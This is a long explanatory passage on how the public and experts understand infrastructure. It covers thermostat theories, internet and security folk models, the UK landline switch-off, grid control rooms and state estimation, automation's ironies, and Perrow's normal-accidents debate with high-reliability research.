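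People may also have little reason to think about how much energy their appliances use. In *Householders' Mental Models of Domestic Energy Consumption*, Gabe-Thomas, Walker and colleagues (2016) gave 57 people in the UK 44 cards, each naming something that uses energy at home, and asked them to group the ones that felt as if they belonged together. Two groupings were common, one of kitchen appliances and one of entertainment devices. Participants agreed little on how to group the rest, and energy consumption was not an important factor in how they sorted the cards. When the researchers tried the same method with foods, seven groupings emerged, so the method can detect shared ideas where people have them.

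Earlier studies cited by Gabe-Thomas and colleagues suggest that people are fairly good at ranking appliances by electricity consumption when asked to, but poor at estimating how much any one appliance uses. The ranking is enough for many decisions. Someone who knows that the dryer uses more than the laptop can tell which to leave off, even without knowing that an hour of drying costs as much as about three days of continuous laptop use.

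### Two theories of the thermostat

People may also manage well with a clear but wrong mental model. In *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, Kempton (1986) interviewed people in Michigan about their heating and identified two theories of what a thermostat does. In the feedback theory, the thermostat senses the room's temperature and switches the furnace on and off to keep it near the setting. In the valve theory, the thermostat works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster.

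For the furnaces Kempton describes, which run at one constant rate, heating engineers regard the feedback theory as simplified but essentially correct. Turning the dial further makes such a furnace run for longer, not harder. (Many newer boilers and heat pumps do vary their output, so the valve theory is less wrong about them.)

One interviewee, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to a car's accelerator. He thought a house stayed at a steady temperature because its occupants had found the setting at which the heat coming in matched the heat escaping. Bill described himself as ignorant about such devices. Unlike the people who overrated their understanding of zips, he had a detailed theory but didn't count it as knowledge.

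Kempton estimated that between 25 and 50 percent of Americans used at least part of the valve theory, but acknowledged that he had little evidence for this. Of the 12 people he interviewed in detail, two gave the full theory and at least three gave part of it. In a Welsh study of 38 newly built houses, 62 percent of residents said that a cold house would warm up faster if the thermostat was turned up fully. Among 43 college students in Massachusetts, between 24 and 46 percent would have set the thermostat above the temperature they wanted, depending on what the researchers had asked them beforehand. Kempton suspected that most people combined the two theories.

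Kempton also had records of thermostat settings from houses in New Jersey. In one house, the setting changed mainly when people got up, went out, ate or went to bed, as one would expect if they held the feedback theory. In another, somebody adjusted it almost every waking hour. Kempton thought the second household held the valve theory, but he had not interviewed either family and acknowledged that the occupants might just have disagreed about how warm the house should be.

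The valve theory is wrong, but it does no harm if the person who holds it turns the thermostat down once the house is warm enough. Suppose, for illustration, that two identical houses are at 12°C on a day when it is 5°C outside. Both owners want 20°C, and each furnace can raise the temperature by 4°C an hour. Anna, who holds the feedback theory, sets her thermostat to 20°C. Ben, who holds the valve theory, sets his to 26°C to warm the house faster. Both houses reach 20°C after two hours. If Ben then turns his thermostat down to 20°C, he has used the same amount of fuel as Anna, but has had to adjust the thermostat twice.

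Ben may be more comfortable if he waits a few minutes. Kempton notes that the walls and furniture are still cold when the air first reaches the right temperature, so a person feels colder than the air temperature would suggest. Letting the air get a little too warm makes up for this, and Ben does so because of the valve theory, though that is the wrong reason.

But if Ben forgets, his furnace runs for another hour and a half and then holds the house at 26°C. A house loses heat roughly in proportion to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures. That difference is now 21 degrees instead of 15, so Ben's house loses 40 percent more heat than Anna's while it stays at 26°C.

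The valve theory also leads people to the right conclusion that turning the heating down at night saves fuel, since it implies that a lower setting always uses less. Some people with the feedback theory get this wrong. One woman told Kempton that her husband saw no point in lowering the thermostat, because reheating the house and everything in it would use up whatever they had saved. Reheating the house takes about as much heat as the furnace did not have to supply while the house cooled. The saving comes from the time in between, when the cooler house loses less heat. At 5°C outside, a house at 15°C loses heat a third more slowly than one at 20°C.

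The husband understood the thermostat better but chose a worse way to heat the house, because he lacked a theory of how houses lose heat. Kempton therefore warned that persuading everyone of the feedback theory could waste energy if it also persuaded them to leave the heating up all night. Teaching the public one correct part of how a system works can make their decisions worse until they learn the next part.

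Later work suggests that people's understanding of the thermostat doesn't divide neatly into two theories. In *Case studies of mental models in home heat control*, Revell and Stanton (2013) recognised the feedback theory in some people's accounts but found others ambiguous. They recommend studying how people understand the whole set of heating controls. *Revisiting home heat control theories through a UK care home field trial* uses a year of radiator settings from 47 flats. About a quarter of the households made few or no adjustments, so it can't have mattered much which theory they held.

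### Does knowledge make people accept new power lines?

In the survey in Norway, Sweden and the UK, people who felt more familiar with the grid and its operator were a little more willing to accept a power line near their home. The correlations were below 0.2, so familiarity accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in acceptance. Trust in the operator had a correlation above 0.5 and accounted for more than 25 percent. These results give slight support to the assumption, sometimes made by developers and experts, that people oppose power lines because they know too little and that better information would win them over. Aas and colleagues stress that they measured how familiar people felt, not what they knew, so a factual quiz might produce different results.

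Learning more may also make people less supportive of electricity infrastructure. Romsdahl and colleagues describe a Swiss study in which many people assumed that renewable energy would come from small local sources and need no new high-voltage lines. Correcting this misunderstanding lowered their acceptance of the lines. In BMG's survey for the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, 74 percent at first said underground cables would be more acceptable than lattice pylons, but only 33 percent still supported them after considering the possible environmental impacts. The drop shows that many people had not thought much about burying cables, but it doesn't show what a fully informed person would prefer, because people usually like an option less after hearing about its drawbacks.

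The largest recent British experiment on the subject, *Public attitudes to network infrastructure* (2024), was about persuasion. The research company Verian randomly divided 3,673 people into six groups, all of which read general information about the electricity network. Five groups then each read a short message about a different benefit of expanding the network: tackling climate change, energy security, efficiency, jobs, or money for local communities. The sixth, the control group, read no message.

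In the control group, 77 percent said that building new infrastructure across Great Britain would be acceptable, compared with 83 percent of those who read about jobs and 82 percent of those who read about climate change. For the other three messages, the figure was 80 or 81 percent, and Verian found no statistically significant increase. If the groups were equal in size, with about 612 people each, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 4.5 percentage points between two of them. The three weaker messages may therefore have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

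Because Verian assigned the messages at random, the experiment is good evidence that a short argument about jobs or climate change can raise acceptance by a few points, at least in the minutes after people read it. The experiment does not test whether knowledge affects acceptance. The control group had also read about the network, so its 77 percent does not show what people think without that information. The messages gave people reasons to want new lines, and someone could be persuaded by jobs without learning what a transmission line does. To measure the effect of knowledge, researchers would need to compare a group that read nothing with one that read a neutral explanation, and quiz the second group to check that it had learned from it.

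Only 61 percent of the control group would accept new infrastructure within 15 minutes' walk of home, even though nobody had proposed to build lines near them. In BMG's three areas, where the plans were real, 49 percent would accept it locally. The two surveys used different methods, but a real plan probably gives people more to object to than a general question does. Aas and colleagues cite a study of an actual line in south-west England in which its expected impacts, trust in the developer and the fairness of the process together explained 31 percent of the variation in attitudes. Personal characteristics and ties to the place each explained 4 percent.

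More recently, van den Broek, de Jager and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the energy transition*, studied people's mental models of the move to cleaner energy in the Netherlands and Norway, looking at how people think 16 components of that change affect one another. The components most central to people's models tended to be the ones most prominent in reviews of national policy, and people also tended to rate them as more effective and more urgent. This suggests that the public has a reasonable idea of what governments are trying to do, perhaps from the news. But people can know which measures a government favours without knowing how the grid keeps supply and demand in balance.

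The BMG, Verian and earlier grid surveys all predate the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, so they can't show what people learned from it. A survey in Oklahoma gives some idea of what people who live with serious outages care about. An ice storm there in October 2020 left nearly 400,000 people without power, some for as long as a week, and a severe freeze caused more outages four months later. Long, Leon-Corwin and colleagues found in *Wats at stake* that residents with less trust in those who maintain the grid were more worried about its condition but less willing to pay for improvements. Residents who worried more, however, were more willing to pay. Distrust could therefore make people more anxious for repairs but less willing to pay the companies that would carry them out.

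## What the public knows about phone networks and the internet

People operate phones and computers every day, so they get much more practice with them than with the power grid. In a survey of 30,698 UK adults between November 2025 and March 2026, the government department for science and technology (DSIT, 2026) found that 76 percent felt able to complete most digital tasks without difficulty. Among internet users, 92 percent had banked online without help in the previous three months. These figures measure functional understanding. Researchers have studied what people think happens after they press "pay" by asking them to draw it.

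### Drawing the internet

Kang, Dabbish and colleagues (2015), in *My Data Just Goes Everywhere*, interviewed 28 people and asked them to draw how the internet works. Those with a background in computer science or a related field tended to draw a complex system with several kinds of hardware and many connections. The others drew simpler pictures that left out the organisations involved and the internet's separate levels, such as the cables, the routers that send data along them, and the websites and apps that depend on both.

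IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published some of the participants' remarks. One person without technical training described going online as "basically asking the Internet for information", which the internet then fetches. This is quite a good functional understanding, since a browser does send requests and get answers. Another participant thought that information "goes everywhere" and that "everybody has access", which is wrong.

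IAPP uses the example of buying shoes on a phone at work. If the phone is on the office Wi-Fi, the employer can usually see which shop's website the buyer visited, but encryption hides the card number. Switching to mobile data hides the visit from the employer but not from the phone company, and the shop learns the same amount either way. Someone who pictures the internet as a single thing that information goes into can't work any of this out. Part of what they lack is organisational understanding, because who can see what depends on which company runs each part of the system.

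People with more detailed models saw more threats to their privacy, possibly because they knew where in the network things could go wrong. One technical participant said that security depends on programmers implementing protocols correctly, and that historically most hadn't. But Kang and colleagues found no direct relationship between technical background and what people did to protect themselves. Participants mostly explained their behaviour by their own experiences and circumstances. Some said they had nothing to hide, some preferred convenience, and some felt they had already lost control of their data. People seemed more careful after a bad experience online.

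Interviews with 28 people can show what kinds of mental models exist, but they can't rule out a link between knowledge and behaviour. In a hypothetical study of that size, 11 of the 14 people with technical training take some precaution, compared with 6 of the 14 without it (79 percent against 43 percent). Even if technical background made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight. A study this small could therefore miss a substantial effect.

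A weak link would still be unsurprising. Kieras and Bovair's point about device controls applies here, since much of what a computer scientist knows about the internet doesn't tell a user what to do. For example, knowing that routers forward packets one step at a time doesn't give anyone a reason to choose a longer password.

### Confidence and quiz answers

Public Interest Registry's 2017 *Internet 101 Survey* compared people's confidence with their factual knowledge. Of the American internet users who took part, 84 percent considered themselves "knowledgeable", but participants did much less well on the factual questions.

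| Question | Percentage correct |
|---|---|
| Are the internet and the World Wide Web the same thing? | 20 |
| What does HTTP mean? | 29 |
| What is a domain name system? | 31 |
| In which decade was the Web invented? | 32 |

The Web is the collection of linked pages that people read in a browser. It is only one of the services that use the internet, along with email and video calls. Browsers request web pages using a set of rules called HTTP, and the domain name system converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses.

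Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. On the HTTP question, 31 percent of participants said they didn't know and 69 percent gave an answer. The announcement doesn't give the number of options, but as an illustration, if there were four and everyone who answered without knowing picked one at random, only about 16 percent of all participants knew the answer. The other 53 percent guessed, and a quarter of them, about 13 percent of all participants, were right by luck.

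Public Interest Registry, the non-profit organisation that manages addresses ending in .org, ran and published the survey and used the results to promote its own educational material. It did not report the sample size. The questions tested vocabulary and history more than knowledge of how the internet works, so someone who could explain how a packet crosses the Atlantic might still put the Web in the wrong decade. The survey also asked people whether they were informed internet *users*, so many of the 84 percent may have meant, correctly, that they could use the internet. The results are weak evidence of an illusion of explanatory depth, though they suggest that confident users often lack basic technical vocabulary.

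### Wrong models of viruses and hackers

People have a more practical reason to think about how computer security works, because they have to decide whether to install an update or open an attachment. In *Folk Models of Home Computer Security* (2010), Rick Wash interviewed 33 home computer users and identified eight folk models, four about viruses and four about hackers. A folk model is a mental model that several people share, whether or not it is right.

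Some people thought that criminals wrote viruses to steal financial details, which gave them a good reason to run antivirus software. Others thought of a virus as a badly written program that caused trouble only if they installed it themselves. They were careful about downloads but saw little point in antivirus software. Some people believed that hackers go after rich or important people. Those who considered themselves neither could conclude that they didn't need to do much to protect themselves.

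Each of these beliefs is true of some attacks, but they are badly wrong about botnets. A botnet is a large group of home computers that an attacker has secretly taken over and uses together, for example to flood a company's website with traffic. The owner of one of these computers may lose no money and notice nothing wrong, and the attacker doesn't care whether she is important. Wash argued that botnets are hard to eliminate partly because many people's models give them no reason to guard against this kind of attack.

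Wash and Rader (2011) concluded in *Influencing Mental Models of Security* that a model doesn't have to be technically correct to lead to good security decisions, so educators need not try to turn everyone into a security expert. Someone who imagines a hacker as a burglar trying door handles along a street misunderstands how automated attacks work, but may still protect her computer with a good password. The valve theory of the thermostat can also be useful despite being wrong. However, Wash and Rader were proposing a programme of research, and had not yet shown that teaching people a useful but simplified model would change what they did.

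In *Too Much Knowledge*, Wash and Rader (2015) surveyed a large representative sample of American internet users about their beliefs and precautions. They report that many people held only weak beliefs about viruses and hackers, and that these people were the least likely to say they protected themselves. This suggests that a vague idea of the danger may be less useful than a definite one, even if the definite one is partly wrong. But the survey can't show whether firmer beliefs lead people to take precautions. Someone with no interest in computers may have weak beliefs and no antivirus software for that reason, and someone who installs the software may form firmer beliefs afterwards to justify the trouble. People may also overstate their precautions.

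### Beliefs about 5G

In DSIT's survey, 94 percent of adults had heard of 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, and 60 percent said they used it. The second figure may be inaccurate, because phones switch between 4G and 5G automatically and their owners may not notice. Neither figure measures what people think 5G does to their health.

False beliefs about phone networks have had serious consequences. In the spring of 2020, people in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts while a rumour was circulating that 5G caused or spread the coronavirus. Some of the masts didn't carry 5G, so the arsonists evidently couldn't tell which ones did. The damage threatened phone service for everyone nearby.

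Some knowledge of physics helps in judging the claim. Radio waves deliver energy in tiny packets called photons. At 3.5 gigahertz, which British networks use for 5G, each photon carries about 0.000014 electronvolts. Knocking an electron out of a molecule, which is how X-rays can damage DNA, typically takes around 10 electronvolts, or about 700,000 times as much. The established effect of strong radio waves on the body is heating, and safety limits keep public exposure well below the level at which this does harm. Few people could check the calculation, and fewer could check the limits, so most have to trust someone else's assessment.

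People could doubt the rumour that 5G caused COVID-19 without knowing any physics. If it were true, countries without 5G should have escaped the disease, and they did not. This evidence may not have persuaded many believers, since someone who distrusts the government and the phone companies may also distrust the figures on where the disease had spread.

### Landlines in a power cut

Britain's replacement of its old telephone network shows how a lack of knowledge could put people at risk. In the old network, the exchange sends electricity down the copper wire along with the call, so a simple corded phone keeps working when the house loses power. A digital landline sends calls over broadband through a router that needs mains electricity, so it stops working in a power cut unless the customer has a back-up battery.

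The UK's analogue phone network is due to close on 31 January 2027. According to ISPreview's *45 Percent of UK Landline Users Confused by Analogue Phone Switch-Off* (2026), 1.5 million lines still used it at the end of July, including about 350,000 at business premises.

Awareness of the switch-off rose substantially between 2021 and 2024. Bellini's *PSTN*, written for the consumer organisation Which?, reports that 74 percent of people with a copper landline did not know about it in late 2021. In 2022 the Communications Consumer Panel, the official body that represents phone and internet customers, found that 48 percent of landline customers were aware of it. By early 2024, when the panel surveyed 6,140 landline owners for *Migration to VOIP*, 77 percent had heard of it. The first survey covered only people with copper lines, so its result is not strictly comparable with the other two, but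 the rise is too large for that difference to explain all of it.

More recent figures look worse. Age UK describes a January 2026 poll of 4,298 people over 50, commissioned by Phonely, a company that sells digital landlines, in which 58.7 percent did not know about the switch-off. But the question was whether people were making plans to switch, with not knowing about the change as one possible answer, which is a poor way to measure awareness. The poll also covered people over 50 in general, while the panel surveyed people with landlines, who have more reason to pay attention. The panel found that landline owners over 65 were largely aware of the change, though more likely than average to be unsure what to do about it.

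Similar caution applies to a survey that ISPreview reported in August 2026. CommunityFibre, a broadband company that sells replacement services, commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults with a landline, and 45 percent were unclear what the switch-off meant for them. ISPreview points out that many may have already switched without realising. More worryingly, 48 percent had not known that the change could affect devices such as personal alarms, and only 12 percent had checked whether their equipment would still work.

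None of these surveys reports how many people know that a digital landline fails in a power cut. In Which?'s survey, 53 percent of landline users were concerned about how they would make a call during a power cut, and one of the main questions people put to the panel was whether the phone would still work. People who assume that the new phone will work like the old one are in more danger than those who know enough to ask.

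Their number may be smaller than it seems, because many landlines already fail in a power cut. A cordless phone's base station needs mains electricity, whichever network carries the call. In the panel's 2024 survey, 21 percent of landline owners had only a corded phone and another 9 percent had both kinds. The switch makes little difference in a power cut to households with only cordless phones. Some of these people may have wrongly believed for years that their landline would work in an emergency, and a survey with questions only about digital landlines would miss them.

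People with alarms that use the phone line face a more serious problem. An older woman who falls at home may press a button on a pendant to call for help through her landline. A digital line may be incompatible with the alarm, and even a compatible line needs power. In the panel's survey, 11 percent of landline owners had a device connected to the line, most often a burglar alarm. Only 49 percent of those owners had told their phone company.

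### When a safer default does more

Ofcom, the communications regulator, asks customers to tell their provider before the change if they have an alarm, or if they have no mobile phone or too little signal at home to call the emergency services. The provider can't tell any of this from its own records, so a customer's protection may depend on her reading the message, realising that it applies to her and calling the provider.

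Comms Council UK's *BT launches new national digital switchover campaign* (2026) cites research finding that 29 percent of UK adults had ignored or delayed answering messages from essential service providers, often because they assumed that the service would continue anyway. This assumption is usually reasonable, because a person who has paid the phone bill for forty years without having to think about the exchange has good evidence that somebody else will look after it.

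Providers don't always ask customers whether they have a mobile phone. Among people who had already switched when the Communications Consumer Panel surveyed them, only 33 percent said their provider had asked. Asking every customer would protect people who don't know that the answer matters.

Phone companies can also find vulnerable customers without relying on them to come forward. According to Rural Services Network's *Over 3 Million UK Households Move To Digital Landlines*, which gives BT's account, 99 percent of local authorities have agreed to share data that helps identify people with telecare alarms. This method will miss someone whose daughter bought the alarm privately, unless the alarm company shares its data too. Partly for this reason, the government and the industry ran a campaign in 2025 to reach the estimated 1.8 million telecare users (Comms Council UK, *PSTN switch-off campaign*,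 2025). This is a narrower and more realistic use of information, since it only has to persuade people to do one specific thing or to get a relative to do it for them.

Kang and colleagues reached a similar view about privacy, recommending policies and systems that protect people without relying too much on their own precautions. For example, browsers and websites now encrypt most connections automatically, which protects a card number sent over café Wi-Fi whether or not its owner has heard of encryption. But encryption can't stop her from typing the number into a fraudulent website. She has to recognise the fraud herself, and knowing how web addresses work may help.

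A default also has to be good enough for the emergency it is meant to cover. In its 2024 report, the Communications Consumer Panel said that back-up batteries for digital landlines were required to last only one hour. That January, Storm Isha left about 53,000 homes in Northern Ireland without power at its height, and more than 40,000 were still without it the next morning. A customer who knew about the one-hour limit could have bought a larger battery or kept a mobile phone charged, though the phone would have worked only if the local mast still had power. A longer minimum would have helped customers who didn't know about the limit.

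## What engineers and grid operators know

The engineers who restore power after a storm know far more about the grid than their customers do, but they too depend on what their colleagues know. If a high-voltage line between two towns disconnects on a hot afternoon, several specialists could each explain part of the event, but probably none could explain it all.

### How the knowledge is divided

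A protection engineer sets the relays, which detect faults and disconnect equipment, often within a tenth of a second. She can explain why a relay reacted to the current it measured. To find out why the current was so high, she would have to ask the market staff, who run the auctions that decide which power stations generate. They know that a cheap power station near a town won the auction, but not how a relay distinguishes a heavy load from a short circuit.

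A planner helped decide years earlier how much power the line should carry. He can explain why the towns have no second line, but he doesn't know which equipment is out of service for maintenance this week. The control-room software supplier's programmers know how the program calculates the flow on each line, but they may know little about this grid. The control-room operators know what to do in the next ten minutes and whom to phone, but they take the relay settings, the demand forecasts and the program's calculations on trust.

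The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), the non-profit company that runs most of the state's grid, divides its work in a similar way. According to CAISO, operations engineers study the coming season and the next day and write the procedures. Other staff balance supply and demand from minute to minute, and a third group tests changes to the control-room software. Wholesale markets have made such divisions matter more. Chao, Oren and colleagues explain in *Interface between Engineering and Market Operations in Restructured Electricity Systems* that operating procedures were once based on reliability alone, but markets add financial incentives that might change them.

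Dividing the work lets each specialist learn more, but one may lack information that another has. For *Perspectives on Real-Time Grid Operating Technologies to Manage Reliability*, Whitely, Isenmonger and Eto (2013) interviewed staff at 11 organisations in western North America. One large organisation had a new project ready to connect before its details were in the network model, the electrical description of the grid that the control room's software uses. The next update was months away, and waiting would have led to large fines under a contract to sell power. Managers let the project start, so until the update the software analysed the grid without it.

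Neighbouring companies also used different names for the same equipment. In one case, operators worked until four in the morning to interpret a notice about equipment due to go out of service at six. These problems can be solved; CAISO, for example, did not let anyone switch on new equipment until it was in the model. The interviews show how such gaps arise but not how common they are, because Whitely and colleagues did not choose a representative sample or check what staff told them, and practice may have improved since 2013.

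### How a control room builds its picture

Instruments on lines, generators and switches send readings to the control room every few seconds. Some equipment has no instruments, and some readings are wrong. A program called a state estimator infers the condition of the whole grid from what is available. It searches for the set of voltages that best fits the readings. If *z* is a reading, *h*(*x*) is what the meter should show when the grid is in state *x*, and *σ* is the meter's typical error, the program chooses the *x* that gives the smallest total, over all the meters, of

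((*z* − *h*(*x*)) / *σ*)²

Dividing by *σ* gives accurate meters more influence.

For example, a substation might have one line bringing in power, metered at 100 megawatts, and two lines taking it out, metered at 62 and 41. The readings can't all be right, because 103 megawatts can't leave when only 100 arrive. If the meters are equally accurate, the best fit changes each reading by one megawatt, to 101 in and 61 and 40 out. If the last meter were missing, the program would estimate the flow on that line at 38. If the last meter were badly wrong and read 14, the program could detect an error but would need readings from elsewhere to identify the faulty meter.

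The calculation also depends on knowing which lines are connected. Whitely and colleagues point out that a state estimator can't infer whether a switch is open if that information is missing. Many switches don't report their position, and the software treats them as closed until someone enters the correct position by hand. If nobody does, the program may adjust good readings to fit the wrong grid or fail to find a solution.

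Contingency analysis, the next step, uses the estimated state to calculate what would happen if a component failed. Suppose line A carries 600 megawatts and line B carries 700, and B can safely carry 900. If A fails, its power spreads over the remaining lines, and 40 percent of it moves to B, which then carries 940. Even before anything fails, the grid violates the N-1 criterion, which requires it to keep working after the loss of any single major component. The operator can have power stations change their output until A carries 500 megawatts. Losing A would then add 200 to B and bring it to its limit.

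The criterion is meant to prevent a cascading failure, in which the loss of one part overloads or disconnects others in turn. If the overload disconnected B, its 940 megawatts would shift to other lines, some of which might disconnect too. After a component fails, North American operators have 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next loss.

### Why engineers can't check every combination

A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single losses. A computer that takes one millisecond to check each loss can check them all in ten seconds. Checking every pair of losses, of which there are about 50 million, would take about 14 hours. There are about 167 billion combinations of three, which would take more than five years.

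About 170 processors working together could check every pair in five minutes, but checking every triple in that time would take more than half a million processors. Each answer also holds for only one pattern of supply and demand, which will have changed by the time a 14-hour calculation finishes. The one-millisecond figure is also optimistic, because it covers only calculating the steady flows after a failure. Simulating how voltages and generator speeds swing in the first few seconds takes much longer.

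Engineers therefore choose to study pairs that could fail for a common reason, such as two lines on the same towers, which one lightning strike can disconnect. They also test each further loss with equipment already out for maintenance, and use quick approximate calculations to rank the possible failures so that they examine only the worst in detail. According to Whitely and colleagues, an engineer preparing the next day's study stresses the model to find its weak links, which also draws on experience.

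If each of the 10,000 components shared a common cause of failure with five others, there would be 25,000 such pairs. Examining only those pairs would leave more than 99.9 percent of all pairs unexamined. The two components in any one of the unexamined pairs are very unlikely to fail together, but there are a great many of these pairs. If every component were unexpectedly out of service for one hour in 10,000, independently of the rest, at least two would be out at the same time about a quarter of the time. This is usually harmless because the second failure tends to come hours after the first, when operators have already adjusted the grid and rerun the analysis.

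Unexamined pairs of failures are most dangerous when one failure causes the other for a reason nobody knows about. For example, a relay with the wrong setting may work normally for years and then disconnect a healthy line because of a fault on a neighboring line. Engineers would correct the setting if they knew about it, but until then they have no reason to study those two lines together.

Operators sometimes know about parts of the grid that their software leaves out. The western grid relied on automatic schemes that cut off a generator or a line under certain conditions, and Whitely and colleagues found that the modelling of these schemes was at an early stage. When operators saw that the analysis left out a scheme they knew was active, they stopped trusting the results and went back to the direct measurements. At one small company, the operators knew the few possible arrangements of their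 grid so well that they saw little use for the software. On a large grid nobody can know all the arrangements, so operators depend more on the software and have more trouble judging when it is wrong.

### Watching operators at work in California

Much of what operators know comes from experience and is hard to write down. Schulman and Roe, in *High Reliability Management* (2008), report on years of research into the California grid, including the state's electricity crisis of 2000 and 2001. *A control room metric for evaluating success and failure* (2017), which builds on that work, describes operators as working between reasoning from the grid's design principles and treating each event as unique. They recognise patterns and remember many scenarios, with a response for each.

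A good operator may therefore understand what the grid will do better than how it works. The Los Angeles Times (2001) described a shift manager, Tim Van Blaricom, who sensed from his screens one January morning that the state's supply was plummeting. He needed to recognise the danger before he could explain its cause.

Operators also change how they work as conditions change. When the grid is calm and they have many options, they prepare alternatives in advance. When conditions become unstable, they improvise. If few options remain, they may accept a risky temporary fix, and in an emergency they can impose a single plan on everyone connected to the grid. The low point of a crisis for customers is when the power goes off, but operators may reach theirs earlier, when they run out of options, and may already be recovering by the time homes lose power.

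These observations are good evidence of how skilled operators work, but weaker evidence that their skill kept the power on, because the researchers could not compare California's grid with an identical one run by less experienced people.

Experience is also less useful when the equipment changes. Wind farms, solar farms and batteries connect to the grid through electronic devices called inverters. How an inverter responds to a disturbance depends largely on its manufacturer's software, whereas a heavy generator's response follows from the physics of its spinning mass. In August 2016 a wildfire caused a fault on a high-voltage line in southern California, and the grid lost about 1,200 megawatts of solar power. Many of the inverters had incorrectly registered a brief distortion of the voltage as a fall in frequency. Operators could see the loss on their screens but needed the manufacturers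 to explain it.

The problem has continued, and in May 2025 the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's main grids, issued its highest-level alert about the performance and modelling of inverter-based equipment. Schulman and Roe studied a grid with far fewer inverters, so we can't tell from their work how well operators' stock of scenarios suits today's grid.

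### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can increase how much operators need to know. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves operators with the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. These are often the hardest, and operators also have to deal with the designers' mistakes.

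Bainbridge wrote about factories, power stations and aircraft, where operators had gone from controlling a process to watching a machine control it. Their skills decline without practice, and few people can stay alert for long when almost nothing happens. When the automation fails, the operator has to take over at short notice, without having followed events closely enough to know how the trouble began. The job then requires more skill than before, because the operator takes over only when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

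Bainbridge also pointed out that operators can't check a computer's decisions by repeating the calculation if the computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can. They can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She supported her argument with earlier studies of skill and attention, but did not test it as a whole.

*Transitioning to Autonomy* (Schulman, 2015) describes software that CAISO introduced on California's grid in 2004 to choose the cheapest power stations every five minutes, with less intervention by operators. Its early errors were easy to spot. One instruction called for five million megawatts, about a hundred times the state's peak demand. Later errors looked plausible, and operators could no longer tell why the software gave some of its instructions. They worked around this by deliberately entering demand forecasts that were too high or too low, to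 push the software towards the result they wanted. The software engineers then used these workarounds to tune the program.

The operators could therefore correct the software without fully understanding it, because they still knew from experience what a sensible instruction looked like. Bainbridge feared that the next generation would lack this experience because it would learn the job after the software had taken over. A later, larger program at CAISO made checking even harder. It calculated prices at 3,000 points on the grid, and one operator said that a difference of a single megawatt, too small for a person to detect, could now matter a great deal. Another complained that the program left no spare capacity to help when problems arose.

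Schulman thinks automation improves reliability where there are few things to control, conditions vary little, and action must be fast. A relay that disconnects a short circuit fits this description well, since no person could react in time. He sees more danger in automation where conditions vary widely and predicting what the system will do takes experience, as in running a whole grid.

### What software engineers learn from breakdowns

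Software engineers can read the programs they maintain, but SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* suggests that this is not enough to understand them. SNAFUcatchers is a group of companies and university researchers who study how engineers deal with breakdowns. About 20 people met in New York in March 2017 and discussed three incidents that engineers had kept from becoming full outages.

In one incident, engineers wanted to set up a single test server. They changed the instructions for building servers so that the new one would get the latest version of Apache, a program that delivers web pages. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes found the new instructions and began installing that version on several hundred working servers, where it failed to start. The engineers had to work out how many more servers they could lose while they looked for the cause. Some of their monitoring tools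 had also stopped because they depended on Apache.

The engineers wrongly believed that their change would affect only one machine. The website stayed up because of another fault. Automatic updates were broken on a few servers, so those servers kept running the old version.

According to SNAFUcatchers, such surprises happen because engineers never see a running system directly. They type commands, read screens, and use a mental model to infer what is happening inside. The model starts out incomplete and goes out of date as colleagues change the software. Unlike people who show the illusion of explanatory depth, the engineers could give detailed explanations, but parts of them described a system that did not exist or no longer existed.

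The report takes its motto, "Woods' theorem", from David Woods, who studies how people handle complex systems. He claims that as a system grows more complex, any one person's model of it rapidly becomes less accurate. This is plausible, but nobody has proved it mathematically, and the report did not measure the accuracy of anyone's model. The companies also chose their own incidents, which probably favoured surprising ones. But when participants heard about another company's breakdown, they often said the same thing had happened to them, which is more telling.

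If a complete mental model is impossible, much of an expert's skill lies in correcting a wrong one quickly. The engineers in the three incidents formed and abandoned several explanations before finding one that worked. Most of the companies' reviews afterwards covered only the technical details. The companies rarely asked whether staffing or pressure to release software quickly had contributed, so engineers could update their model of the program and still know little about the organisation that kept changing it.

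Grid companies also rely on software, and their experts can be wrong about it in the same way. NERC (2015) describes a change to a company's computer system that tests and experienced staff had indicated would be harmless. It had caused no trouble on an identical server, but this time the control room lost the signal showing that its measurements were arriving. Staff restored the signal by switching back to another centre, and the company then gave grid data priority over other traffic on their shared router.

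### Are accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time or spare capacity for dealing with it. By "normal" Perrow meant that accidents follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare. *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant: "The system caused the accident, not the operators".

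Perrow thought that no organisation could fully meet the demands of a system that is both tightly coupled and complex, because meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet. Tight coupling leaves no time for debate, so it requires strict procedures and central control. Complexity produces situations that no procedure covers, so people on the spot have to use their own judgement.

In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley began to study organisations that seemed to run complex systems reliably despite Perrow's dilemma. According to *The beginnings of HRO research*, they looked at air traffic control, electric grids and the US Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers. Members of this high-reliability school concluded that careful training, backup staff and equipment, and constant attention to small faults can keep serious errors very rare. Their answer to the dilemma is that an organisation can follow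 strict procedures in ordinary times and let the people with the most relevant knowledge take charge in an emergency. California's operators showed this flexibility when they moved between planning, improvising and imposing a single plan.

In the late 1990s California broke up the utilities' control of its electricity system and introduced a market, so many companies with competing interests had to cooperate to keep the power on. This was close to a test of both theories, which implied that reliability would suffer. But de Bruijne and van Eeten report in *Systems that Should Have Failed* that rolling blackouts during the crisis lasted 27 hours in total, spread over eight days. The lost electricity would have supplied every home in the state for no more than an hour. That was within the normal range for the old utilities.

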